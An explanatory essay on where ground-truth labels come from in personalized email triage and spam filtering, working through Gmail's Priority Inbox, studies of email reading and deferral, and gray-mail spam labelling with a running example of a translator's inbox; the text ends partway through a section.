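# Where the ground-truth label comes from in personalized AI filtering and triage

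## What a ground-truth label is, and why a personal filter lacks one

A personalized filter is software that sorts incoming material for one person. Mail programs use such filters to move some messages to the top of the inbox and others into a side folder. Social networks use them to order posts, and newer assistants built on language models use them to choose which messages to draft replies to. This sorting is usually called triage, and it assigns each item an action, such as show now, reply, defer or hide.

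A freelance translator has ten new emails, and her mail program can highlight a few of them. Email 1 is from a client who needs a deadline confirmed, email 2 is a friend's joke that calls for a reply, email 3 announces a shoe sale, and email 4 is a reminder from the tax office. Emails 5 and 6 are gossipy newsletters, email 7 is a notice of changed terms from her landlord, email 8 is a form from her daughter's school, and emails 9 and 10 are advertisements. The filter highlights 1 to 4. To judge how well the filter did, or to build a better one, somebody needs a list of the emails it should have highlighted, and the translator has never written one. She is unlikely to start, because she would have to read all the mail first, which is the work the filter is meant to save her.

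### What a label does

In machine learning, an item's ground-truth label is the answer that developers treat as correct for it. The glossary of the FDA, the US medical regulator, lists "ground truth" as a synonym for "reference standard", which means the best available method for establishing the true state of what is being examined.

Developers use labels in both training and evaluation. In training, the program receives the features of a past email (its sender, its subject, the words in the body) and computes a probability that the email belongs among the highlighted ones. A training procedure compares that probability with the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and adjusts the program's weights so that its output for a similar email will be closer to the label. After many thousands of emails, the program has learned to predict the label, whatever that label is. In evaluation, developers run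 the finished program on emails not used in training and count how often its output matches the label.

Keeping the test emails separate guards against a program that has merely memorized its examples, but not against a badly chosen label. If the labels in both sets record which emails the translator opened, a program can score very well at predicting opens, but the score doesn't show whether opens were worth predicting.

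### The expert who is missing

Medical classifiers usually get their labels from experts. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looks for three eye diseases in photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists each read all 6,904 photographs without seeing the program's output. When they disagreed, each reread the photograph with the others' first readings available, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disagreements. For diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, the specialists' first readings agreed with a kappa of 0.896. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For age-related macular degeneration, kappa was 0.658, and the share of photographs called diseased ranged from 7.8% for one specialist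 to 17.4% for another. The senior ophthalmologist could not give a definite answer on macular degeneration for 131 photographs, so the researchers excluded them from that analysis.

So medical labels are imperfect too, and many were made with less work than these. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets that developers had used to test eye-imaging programs. Of these datasets, 17% had only one labeller, and the documentation for about a third did not give the number.

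Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, conclude from cases like these that people construct every ground truth through choices about sources, categories and labellers, and that other choices would have produced a different one. One example is a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which those were. In another example, a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained a new program, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues recommend scoring models against more than one ground truth.

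Their argument narrows the gap between the retina and the inbox, but I would not say it closes it.

When the specialists disagree about something in the patient's eye, a further test can sometimes settle it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of growths on the surface of the eye, the labels came from laboratory examination of tissue, and the researchers treated agreement with specialists' opinion as a separate outcome. The patient's wishes don't affect whether the tissue is benign. No laboratory test can determine whether email 7 deserved the translator's attention that morning, because that depends on her lease, her plans and how much she minds surprises. Another translator with the same ten emails could want a different four, and neither would be mistaken.

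Outsiders can label what can be determined from a message's text. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) found that two outside readers agreed closely with an inbox's owner on what kind of message each email was, but hardly better than chance on which ones needed a reply.

### What the user supplies instead

Without an expert, developers turn to the user. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a correction or a spam report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a sign of preference, such as opening, replying to, lingering on or ignoring an item. Explicit feedback is clearer, but most people seldom give it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this scarcity as the reason designers so often infer preferences from behaviour in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants that adapt to their users. Behaviour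 is plentiful but noisy. A click may be an accident, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, and a missing click may only mean that the user never saw the item.

A label built from such signals is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes how Gmail's Priority Inbox uses actions such as opening and replying as a proxy for importance.

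The literature describes three main kinds of preference that the proxy might stand in for. Revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from their choices. *Compass* (2026), a paper on adjusting social media feeds, traces the habit of learning from clicks, watch time and likes to this idea from economics. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Reflective preference is what a person would want after considering the matter with adequate information. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, call these "considered preferences" and add two more conditions, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. They note that many people deplore the heated tone of online discussion but still engage with posts that provoke outrage. Philosophers disagree about what this reflection involves, and *Recommended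 Selves* (2026) holds that behavioural data cannot reveal what people want their own preferences to be.

Whether feedback is explicit does not determine what kind of preference it expresses. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* classifies a "like" as explicit feedback because the user presses the button on purpose, while *Compass* groups it with behaviour that reveals preferences. Both classifications are reasonable, since a person can press the button deliberately and later regret its effect on the feed.

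### Ten emails, three scores

Suppose the translator opened emails 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and replied to 1 and 2. On Sunday evening, after reading all ten and thinking them over, she concludes that 1, 4, 7 and 8 belonged at the top. Any of these three sets can serve as the label. A false positive is an email that the filter highlighted but that isn't in the chosen set. A false negative is an email in the set that the filter didn't highlight. Accuracy is the share of all ten emails for which the filter's decision matches the label.

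| Label | Emails to highlight | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 5, 6 | 7/10 |
| Replied | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | 8/10 |
| Considered view | 1, 4, 7, 8 | 2, 3 | 7, 8 | 6/10 |

The filter highlighted the same emails, 1 to 4, in every row. Highlighting the tax reminder in email 4 is a mistake under two of the labels and correct under the third.

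Choosing the label that gives the highest score would be a poor idea. Replies give the highest score, but a filter that highlighted nothing would also get 8/10 on replies, because eight of the ten emails received no reply. Training makes the choice matter more. Suppose developers improve the filter until it predicts opens perfectly, so that it highlights emails 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Its accuracy on opens rises from 7/10 to 10/10, but its accuracy against the translator's considered view falls from 6/10 to 3/10, because it now gets only emails 1, 9 and 10 right. The emails are invented, and the labels may overlap far more in a real inbox. A developer has to measure that overlap, which requires the considered labels that the developer set out to do without.

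### The price of a mistake

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, but the translator may not. She loses a few seconds if the filter highlights a joke, and missing a notice from her landlord could have much worse consequences.

A more generous filter that highlights emails 1 to 8 has the same accuracy as the original, 6/10. By her considered view, it makes four false positives (2, 3, 5 and 6) and no false negatives. If each false positive carries a penalty of 1 and each false negative a penalty of *c*, the original filter's total is 2 + 2*c* and the generous filter's is 4, so they tie when *c* is 1. If a missed email is ten times as bad as a needless highlight, the totals are 22 and 4, and the generous filter is better. If clutter bothers her more than omissions do, and *c* is one half, the totals are 3 and 4, and the original is better. Two people could therefore agree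 on the right label for all ten emails and still need different filters.

In medicine, the profession can decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Baek and colleagues set their program's threshold to catch 99% of diseased photographs, reasoning that a missed disease is generally the worse error in screening. Email has no such convention, and practitioners' assumptions about it can be wrong. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) gave people 20 emails to handle with a program that highlighted meeting requests. Both versions were right on half of the emails, but one made eight false positives and two false negatives, while the other made two false positives and eight false negatives. The researchers expected people to favour the version with few false positives, as practitioners commonly believed. Instead, the 325 participants in the analysis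 gave the version with many false positives a higher average acceptance score, 5.65 out of 7 against 5.12, and also thought it was more accurate.

Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that the effort of recovering from each error explains the result, since a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to enter a missed meeting by hand. A slight difference between the tasks could also explain it. Each version detected five requests correctly, so people with the first version had seven genuine requests in their mail and people with the second had thirteen. The finding is also an average, while a filter for one person needs to reflect how much each kind of error matters to that person.

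### Three separate questions

A report that a filter is "80% accurate" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Several standards could define a correct decision for the translator's inbox, including her replies, her Sunday verdict and any rule she might state in advance, such as "clients first". More data can show how far these standards diverge, but somebody still has to choose which one the filter should follow.

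Even if everyone settles on the Sunday verdict, no mail server has a record of it, so developers must work from traces that are more or less closely related to it. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the topics people said they wanted, the articles a mobile news app recommended and the articles people clicked, and found that none of these records could stand in for another. The data covered six months, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Stated topics matched clicks better than chance, but only in part. The recommendation lists contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% predicted by a baseline drawn from the same dates' candidate articles, and many clicks came through other routes in the app. A click recorded only that an article had opened, not whether anyone read it.

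Xu and colleagues describe personalization as a closed loop, in which an assistant's actions shape later interactions and the results refine its picture of the user. In the translator's inbox, the filter can alter the evidence more easily than the standard. She may have opened the shoe sale only because the filter highlighted it at the top. If so, highlighting it raised the filter's accuracy on opens from 6/10 to 7/10, because without this presentation bias she would have opened only emails 1, 2, 5 and 6. Email 7 shows the opposite problem, one-sided feedback. The filter kept the landlord's notice out of sight, she did not open it, and its log entry is now the same as the advertisements'.

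The standard can also change. If months of highlighted sales lead the translator to care about shoes, her Sunday verdict will change too, and email 3 may belong at the top. That would be a preference shift, a change in what she wants. But her click log could look the same if her preferences had stayed the same and she had clicked only because of where the emails were placed.

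## Gmail's Priority Inbox: acting on a message counts as importance

When Google launched Priority Inbox in 2010, it had to choose one of the translator's possible labels for everyone who used Gmail. The feature puts the mail a person is likely to find important above the rest, and Google wanted it to work from the first day without asking anyone to label anything. So its engineers defined importance by what people do with a message after it arrives. Aberdeen and colleagues give this definition as a formula in a short research note, along with several reasons to be wary of it.

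Google's help page *Importance markers in Gmail* still lists which emails a person opens, answers, stars, archives or deletes among the signals that a message is important. Microsoft's Exchange team, whose mail server ran more than 300 million mailboxes, took a similar approach. As Winn explains in *Uncluttering Your Inbox*, the team wanted to predict whether a user would reply to a new email, delete it or leave it unread, and then move mail the user was unlikely to read or act on to a separate place.

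### The label as a formula

For each incoming message, Priority Inbox estimates a probability:

p = Pr(a ∈ A, Tmin < t < Tmax | f, s)

Here *a* is the user's action on the message, and *A* is the set of actions that count as signs of importance, such as opening the message, replying to it or correcting the filter by hand. The time between delivery and action is *t*, the message's features are *f*, and *s* means the user has had an opportunity to see the message. So *p* is the chance that a user who could have seen the message acts on it within the time limits.

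Engineering constraints helped to set those limits. Tmin, which is under 24 hours, gives people time to react before the system labels a message, but it also depends on how often Google could update its models. Tmax is measured in days, because Google had to store each message's features until the waiting period ended. Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, people who take longer than Tmax to deal with their mail generate no training data.

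Once the outcome is known, the system computes an error, *e*, which tells it how far and in which direction to adjust:

| What happened | Error *e* |
|---|---|
| The user had no chance to see the message, or the delay fell outside the limits | 0 |
| The user took an action in *A* | 1 − *p* |
| Anything else | −*p* |

If the system gave a message a probability of 0.3, the error is 0.7 if the user opened it and −0.3 if the user saw the inbox and left the message alone. Taken literally, the first row would also discard replies that come before Tmin, including some of the most eager responses. The stated purpose of Tmin suggests that the engineers meant it as a waiting time before judgement, but this isn't clear from the formula.

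Without the condition *s*, the system would treat every message that arrived during a user's two-week holiday as unimportant. The system applies the condition by checking when the user was last active in Gmail. But a user can be active in Gmail without noticing a particular message, as the translator was when she missed her landlord's notice. The condition therefore does much less to protect messages that are poorly placed in the inbox.

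### One shared model and many small corrections

The system uses several hundred features. Some are social, such as the percentage of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. Others record subject words that have recently been associated with the user acting on mail, whether the user started the thread, and which labels the user's filters attach. The software divides continuous quantities into ranges and treats each range as a binary feature.

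Google had a glut of data about users in general and very little about any one of them. The engineers therefore added two models together. Writing *z* for the total score:

z = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights *g* belong to a global model that all users share, and the weights *w* belong to one user. The second sum also includes features that exist only for that user. The second equation is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5.

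The system holds the global weights fixed while it updates the personal ones, so *w* only has to record how this user differs from users in general. Someone with no history can get the global prediction.

Each message updates the recipient's weights once, by this rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + fᵢ × sgn(e) × max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

sgn(*e*) is +1 or −1 and sets the direction. The tolerance ε makes the system ignore small errors, which helps when the data are noisy. The squared length of the feature vector, ‖f‖², is the number of active features when every feature is 0 or 1. *C* controls how aggressively the system responds.

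If email 5 in the translator's inbox, one of the gossipy newsletters, has four active features and a predicted probability of 0.3, and she opens it, then *e* is 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.1, the numerator is 0.6. With *C* at 0.5, the denominator is 4 + 1 = 5, so each of the four weights rises by 0.6/5 = 0.12. This raises the score by 0.48, and the next newsletter with the same four features gets a probability of about 0.41. If she had ignored the first one, each weight would have dropped by only 0.04, because the model had assigned that outcome a higher probability, and the next newsletter would have got about 0.27.

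Suppose she now corrects the filter by hand. Aberdeen and colleagues raise *C* for such corrections because they are more confident in the label. They also use higher values for personal models than for the global one, and higher still for new users. They don't publish the values, but if *C* is 5 in this example, the denominator becomes 4.1 and each weight rises by about 0.146. The next newsletter then gets about 0.43.

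A tenfold increase in *C* moved the weights only 22% further, which is surprisingly little for a deliberate judgement, and no value of *C* could raise them by more than 0.6/4 = 0.15. To make corrections count for much more than opens, the engineers would have to lower *C* for opens. At 0.05, for instance, an open would add only about 0.043 to each weight. Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, reported complaints from early users that the system didn't learn fast enough and announced that Google had made it "much more responsive" to manual corrections.

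### The threshold

The program still has to decide how high the probability *p* must be before a message goes to the top. As with the translator's inbox, that depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. If missing an important message is *c* times as bad as highlighting an unimportant one, highlighting is better when *p* × *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). For someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.09. For someone who minds clutter twice as much as misses, it is about 0.67. The newsletter at 0.41 would go to the top for the first person but not the second, even if both were equally likely to open it.

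Aberdeen and colleagues found huge variation in how much important mail people wanted, which "can not be correlated with their actions", so Google could not infer a user's preference from behaviour. They also noticed that many people open a lot of mail that is "interesting" rather than "important", so the number of messages a person opens is a poor guide to how many they want highlighted.

Priority Inbox gave each user a personal threshold and adjusted it using their manual markings. If a user marked several messages as important, or several as unimportant, the system shifted the threshold immediately. Priority Inbox could start working without explicit labels, but it needed them to learn how much mail each user wanted marked as important.

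### What 80% accuracy measures

On a control group, the filter's decisions matched the implicit label about 80% of the time, plus or minus 5 points. Aberdeen and colleagues think this figure "is better than it seems". The filter's false negative rate was three to four times its false positive rate, and since people read mail they admit is unimportant, many of those false negatives were correct from the user's point of view.

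Some invented numbers help to check the argument. Out of 1,000 messages, let the user act on 400. A false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 35% then fit the published results, and the messages divide like this:

| | User acted | User did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 260 | 60 |
| Not highlighted | 140 | 540 |

The filter agrees with the label on 260 + 540 = 800 messages. If half of the 140 "missed" messages were interesting to the user but not important, the filter was right to leave those 70 out, and its accuracy, judged by what the user considers important, rises to 87%. But the user must also have opened some unimportant mail among the 260 messages that count as successes. If half of those were unimportant too, 130 successes become mistakes, and accuracy drops to 74%.

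So the paper's claim holds only if the filter put relatively few of the merely interesting messages at the top. That may have happened if people open such mail less predictably. But the error rule gives an opened newsletter and an opened letter from a client the same label, so the model had little besides manual corrections to learn the difference from.

Accuracy was also 2 or 3 points higher among active users of Priority Inbox than in the control group. Aberdeen and colleagues attribute this to presentation bias, the effect illustrated by the translator's shoe sale. In the invented inbox, moving just 20 or 30 of the 60 unwanted highlights from the right-hand column to the left would produce the same difference.

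I would be cautious about the exact size of this effect, since active users may differ from the control group in other ways. For example, they may correct the filter more often and so have better-tuned models. The difference in accuracy also doesn't show how the effect builds up. When the display causes a user to open a message, the filter trains on that opening as evidence of importance, which raises the weights for similar messages. Microsoft's clutter filter could reinforce its own decisions in the opposite direction, because mail in a separate folder is easier to leave unread, and the filter treats unread mail as clutter.

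### Corrections by hand

Manual markings avoided this circularity, since a user who marks a message as important is judging its importance. Aberdeen and colleagues collected 160,000 of them and used them to compare three versions of the system. Measured against the markings, the global model alone had an error rate of 45%. Adding personal weights reduced it to 38%, and then adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%.

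The 31% error rate and the 80% accuracy describe different collections of mail. The error rate covers only messages that users marked, and people seldom mark a message that the filter has already put in the right place. The markings arise largely from the filter's mistakes, as Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge, so they over-represent hard cases. They also come only from people who take the trouble to correct software. The markings therefore cannot show how often the filter was wrong about ordinary mail.

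The comparison between the three versions is more useful, because all three were tested on the same markings. Adding personal weights brought 7 of the 14 points of improvement, and adding thresholds brought the other 7. The threshold is a single number per person that Google had been unable to infer from behaviour, yet it helped as much as all the personal weights learned from behaviour. However, the thresholds were also set using markings, and Aberdeen and colleagues do not report whether they tested them on separate ones. If they didn't, some of the 7 points from the thresholds came from fitting them to the same markings used in the test.

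Google also compared reading time among employees who received similar amounts of mail. The roughly 2,000 who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail overall and 13% less time reading unimportant mail than those who didn't. For Gmail users in general, Takacsi-Nagy reported that typical Priority Inbox users spent 15% less time reading email than nonusers, and that they spent 43% more time on important mail than on unimportant mail.

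These numbers are encouraging if the aim is to save time, but neither source describes assigning the feature to people at random, and people who adopt a tool for handling mail quickly may already have been quicker. If the filter itself decided which mail counted as important, comparing time spent on important and unimportant mail is also a problem, because people would be spending longer on messages the filter had picked as likely to get a response. Measuring time saved also doesn't distinguish between skipping an advertisement and skipping a notice from the landlord.

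### From an open to a judgement

The label assumes that opening a message means paying attention to it, and that attention means importance. Researchers at Microsoft have examined both assumptions.

*Characterizing Reading Time on Enterprise Emails* (Li, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2020) analysed two weeks of logs from just over a million users of a workplace email service, including 141 million reading events on the desktop version. It measured reading time as the time between opening and closing each email. When the researchers tested this method on themselves, moving quickly through the inbox with the arrow keys produced "reading events" of less than a second, so they excluded these from the data. Of the remaining desktop readings, 55.6% lasted less than ten seconds and 12% lasted more than three minutes. The researchers suspect that in many of the longer readings the person was doing something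 else, possibly away from the computer.

Reading time carries some information about importance, since people spent longer on mail from humans than on mail from machines, and the least time on promotions and spam. But it also depended on the device, the time of day and the number of meetings in the reader's calendar. A label that counted only long opens could therefore miss important messages that were read quickly on a busy day.

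Alrashed, Lee and colleagues tested the second assumption directly in *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance*. They collected people's judgements of how significant particular personal and work emails were, and compared these with the actions taken on those emails. They combined everything a person had done with an email into one summary, using two methods. One was a fixed formula that gave each type of action a weight, and they tried several ways of choosing the weights. The other was a model trained to predict the judgement from the actions.

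Actions and judgements were positively correlated, so actions are some evidence of importance. But the strength of the correlation varied from person to person, and people acted differently on personal and work mail. The researchers then used the action summaries as labels for a system that predicts an email's significance when it arrives, which is close to what Priority Inbox does. Its predictions agreed with human assessments more than they disagreed, but "not at statistically strong levels". *The relationship between actions and significance of email*, Alrashed's 2019 master's thesis at MIT, presents the same findings.

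The translator opened and answered emails 1 and 2, only opened 3, 5 and 6, and did nothing with 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Any formula based on opens and replies has to treat the last five alike, whatever weights it uses, although her Sunday verdict puts three of them at the top and the two advertisements at the bottom. The best possible rule based on these two actions matches her verdict on 7 out of 10 emails, but no sensible designer would choose it, because it counts the mail she ignored as important and the mail she only opened as unimportant.

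Recording more actions could help. If she had deleted the advertisements unread and left the other three emails in her inbox, the five would no longer look the same. This is a good reason to combine many actions, as Alrashed and colleagues did. But leaving an email in the inbox is a sign of importance only for people who clear out the rest, which may be part of why the correlation varied so much between individuals. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that better agreement may require predictions tailored to each person. A system would still need some of a person's own judgements, though, to learn what that person's deletions and delays mean.

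### Paying for some labels

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2011) at IBM did ask for those judgements. In *EPIC*, they built a priority filter for workplace email and evaluated it on 2,064 messages with priority annotations from 11 users, an average of about 190 each. The filter still used behaviour, including how often the user read, answered or filed a given sender's mail and how long replies usually took, but only as features for predicting the annotations. Priority Inbox can use an open both as a feature for predicting the importance of future messages and as the label for the message opened.

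EPIC's accuracy was 81.3%, almost the same as Priority Inbox's, but the two figures are not comparable. EPIC was scored against annotations from 11 people, while Priority Inbox was scored against Gmail users' later behaviour.

Lu and colleagues also note that the mail program they worked with already had an importance label, set by the sender. Recipients often left messages marked highly important unread once they saw that the sender was, for example, an administrator who wanted a form filled in. In these cases, the recipient's neglect was probably better evidence of how important the message was than the sender's label.

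One way to reduce human annotation is to combine a small set of careful human labels with many noisy ones. *Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (Shu, 2020) does this to recognize what an email asks for. If someone sets up a meeting after receiving an email, the email probably contained a scheduling request, so the action can serve as a noisy label. In experiments on three such tasks, adding the noisy labels improved the results.

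This may not work as well for importance, because outside annotators can't supply the clean labels, so each recipient would have to provide some. Privacy makes outside checking even harder. When Google's engineers debugged Priority Inbox, they looked only at the features and models of their own accounts.

### Mail that people put off

People also leave a message unanswered because it matters. In *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019), Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues interviewed 15 people at Microsoft, all of whom said they often read an email and left it for later. The main reason was the time or effort the email would take. The sender, the number of other recipients, the reader's workload and the urgency also played a part. One person also sometimes delayed a reply to avoid seeming "too available".

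The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in two weeks of logs from 40,000 Outlook users. They counted an email as deferred if the user read it in one session and first replied to it or forwarded it in a later one. A session ended after ten minutes of inactivity. By this definition, people deferred 3% of all messages. They replied to or forwarded only about 10% of messages, and 26% of those responses were deferred.

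Deferred messages looked more important than other messages. Automatic classifiers found a request for a reply in 20% of them, compared with 10% of the others. Deferred messages also had fewer recipients, an average of 3.9 compared with 7.0. The comparison is a little unfair, because every deferred message in these data eventually got a response and most of the others never did. Sarrafzadeh and colleagues therefore also looked at answered mail as a whole, which had an average of 3.5 recipients. Deferred mail resembled answered mail in its sender, recipients and content, and a long delay did not suggest that a message was like the mail people ignore.

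How quickly people act on an email seems to depend more on ease and urgency than on importance. For *Exploring Email Triage*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and Shokouhi (2019) asked 91 employees what led them to deal with an email right away. The most common reason, given by 87.7%, was that it contained a question they could answer immediately. Urgency came next at 86%, while 52.6% cited the sender's rank. When asked which messages they handled first, 46% chose those that were easy to delete or archive, and 28% chose those important to their work.

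Cox, Bird and colleagues, in *Prioritizing unread e-mails*, found something similar in a field experiment. They sent 45 people 360 emails each over three weeks, with inbox cues such as how urgent a response was and how long it would take. People answered the urgent emails before the important ones and the short ones.

How much deferral damages a label depends on which action the label uses. The effect on Priority Inbox is fairly small, because someone who defers an email has usually opened it, and opening counts as acting on it. A filter that learned from replies would do worse, and one that learned from quick replies would do worse still, since it would favour easy questions over hard ones. Even Priority Inbox would miss an important email if the recipient recognized a difficult job from the subject line and left the email unopened for more than a week. Some responses also leave no trace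 on the original message, so none of these labels would record them. Several people interviewed by Sarrafzadeh and colleagues dealt with deferred mail by starting a new thread, phoning the sender or talking to them in person.

Mail programs let users flag a message or mark it as unread as a reminder to return to it. Sarrafzadeh and colleagues took 10,551 messages that people had marked in one of these ways, excluded those that got a response at the first sitting, and tried to predict which of the others would get one later. Only about 14% did. The rest may include messages that people forgot, dealt with by other means or answered after the two weeks of data ended, but the log doesn't show which. A reminder tool trained on later replies would learn to leave out most of the messages that people had marked for their own attention.

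## Spam filters: user reports, disputed mail and hidden mail

Most mail programs have a button for reporting spam, so spam filters get plenty of explicit feedback, while Priority Inbox had little. When the translator reports the shoe sale email as spam, there is no need to guess what an open or a delay meant.

User reports are a poor ground truth for spam. A user may report a message by mistake, or delete an unwanted one without reporting it. She may also report a shop's message that another customer wants. If the filter moves a message to a spam folder she never opens, she cannot correct the mistake. Researchers have found good ways to correct careless labels, but these override a person's label when most others disagree, which is unfair to someone who simply wants different mail.

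### When the filter is more accurate than its labels

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people get 3% to 7% of messages wrong when they sort them into spam and "ham" (legitimate mail). The best filters get about 0.5% wrong when researchers train and test them on carefully labelled mail. Labels from a spam button may be wrong more often than those from people sorting messages, because developers usually assume that every unreported message is ham.

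Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, the labels are wrong on 60 of them and the filter is wrong on 5. There are only two possible answers, so when the label and the filter are both wrong about a message, they agree, and the test counts the filter as right. If all 5 of the filter's errors fall among the 60 bad labels, the filter disagrees with the labels on the other 55 messages and appears to have an error rate of 5.5%. If none of them do, it disagrees on 65 messages and appears to have an error rate of 6.5%. In general:

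apparent error = filter error + label error − 2 × (share of messages on which both are wrong)

A filter with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error rate between 5.0% and 7.0% on the same test, so it could appear more accurate than the better filter. This could happen if the worse filter had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, since the test would count those mistakes as correct.

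TREC, a series of public evaluations of search and filtering software, tried to avoid this problem by making better labels. Its 2005 spam test used emails from the energy company Enron that had become public during a criminal investigation. The coordinators labelled the messages themselves, following a written definition of spam as unsolicited, unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. They could often judge the relationship from the text, but they had to guess whether an Enron employee had wanted the message.

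Web volunteers later labelled the same messages in a project called SpamOrHam. Cormack and Kołcz took 80,476 messages that had at least two volunteer labels and picked two for each, one to represent the user's label and one to act as referee. The two labels disagreed on 10% of the messages. If each volunteer errs independently with probability *e*, exactly one of them is wrong with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so an error rate of about 5.2% would produce roughly the observed 10%. Where the user's label and TREC's label differed, the referee agreed with TREC 4,068 times and with the user 1,467 times. This comparison only requires a referee who is independent and right more often than chance, so the referee didn't have to be an expert.

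Cormack and Kołcz then made another set of labels by fusing the scores of 17 filters run over the messages. To put the scores on a common scale, they took the logarithm of a ratio for each message and filter, dividing the number of spam messages the filter had scored no higher by the number of ham messages it had scored no lower. They combined the 17 results into one score with logistic regression and set the cut-off so that the error rates on spam and ham were equal. The best single filter had a measured error of 6.76% against the referee's labels, 1.82% against TREC's and 0.85% against the fused labels.

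Filters can be more accurate than the labels they were trained on because random mistakes mostly cancel out. If volunteers label 1,000 copies of a spam advertisement and get 50 wrong, a filter trained on those labels follows the 950 correct ones and classifies every copy as spam.

The lowest of the three figures may not be the most accurate, since the fused labels came from the filters under test. Cormack and Kołcz warn of "group think", because all the filters used only the message text. But they also found, using the volunteer referee, that even the best single filter was more accurate than TREC's labels. This is fairly good evidence that the fused labels were an improvement and didn't just make the filters look better.

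However, it depends on their definition of accuracy. They defined the true class of a message as the majority opinion of an imaginary, infinite population of volunteers, so anyone in the minority is mistaken by definition. This does little harm with a fake lottery prize, but it can do more with a newsletter, which some recipients want and others don't.

Cormack and Kołcz also applied the method to 198,574 messages that a large email provider's customers had received and labelled themselves. Measured error fell again, from 6.02% to 2.57% for one of the filters. They read the drop as a sign of random error in the original labels. Some of the drop could equally have come from recipients who labelled their mail correctly but wanted different things.

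### Messages with no single right answer

In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz use "gray mail" for messages that people could reasonably consider either spam or good. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users like to receive unsolicited offers from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third call such offers spam. A single user can also change how they label a newsletter, because people who tire of one often start reporting it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

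The researchers had unusually good data because recipients labeled their own mail. Microsoft's Hotmail service polled more than 100,000 volunteers a day, sending each a copy of a message addressed to them and asking whether it was good or spam. To test ways of finding gray mail, Yih and colleagues examined 418 messages from late 2006 and judged 163 of them (39%) to be gray. That isn't a reliable estimate of how common gray mail is, since they don't explain how they chose the messages. They also judged as outsiders whether recipients might disagree.

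Looking for messages that a spam filter scored near 50% worked badly as a way to find gray mail. Yih and colleagues suggest that an uncertain score may instead indicate spam disguised to fool the filter. The most precise method over most of the range used the volunteers' disagreements directly. Software reduced each message to a short fingerprint of its content and grouped near-identical messages into campaigns. If a campaign had more than ten messages and the volunteers had called between 20% and 80% of them spam, the researchers treated all of its messages as gray and trained a detector on them. They then trained one spam filter on gray mail and another on the rest, which reduced missed spam by roughly 2% to 6%.

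Chang, Yih and McCann measured the disagreement on a larger scale in a 2008 follow-up, *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*. Volunteers had labelled 2,672,222 messages in April and May 2007, and 848,153 of these belonged to campaigns of at least five messages. Of the campaign messages, 28.6% were in campaigns that everyone called spam, 4.6% were in campaigns that everyone called good, and 66.8% were in campaigns with mixed labels. Some of the disagreement was surely carelessness, so the researchers also gave a stricter figure, 25.4%, which counts only campaigns where 20% to 80% of the labels were spam. Gray mail therefore made up between 8.1% and 21.2% of all the messages, or more if small campaigns escaped detection.

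A filter that treats every copy of a message alike will make errors whenever recipients disagree about whether it is spam. If 3 of 20 recipients call a campaign spam, the filter makes the fewest errors by delivering all 20 copies, and it is still wrong 3 times. Chang and colleagues calculate that a perfect filter of this kind would have made 41,068 errors, or 1.54% of all messages. This is too low by their other figures, since about 215,000 messages were in campaigns where at least a fifth of the recipients disagreed with the majority, which implies at least 43,000 errors. The paper also gives 41,068 as the number of campaigns, so one of the two numbers may be a mistake.

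In their next experiment, Chang and colleagues "cleaned" the data by changing every label in a campaign to the majority's choice, first in the training mail only, then in the test mail only, then in both. Cleaning the training mail barely helped. The filter looked much better when they cleaned the test mail, but its decisions were the same as before. It looked better only because the cleaning had replaced the labels of recipients who disagreed with the majority.

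So they built a filter that could treat two recipients differently. It combines a content model, which all users share, with a very small user model that records only what proportion of a person's mail is spam. In terms of odds (the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it isn't), the rule is:

combined odds = content odds × user's odds / average odds

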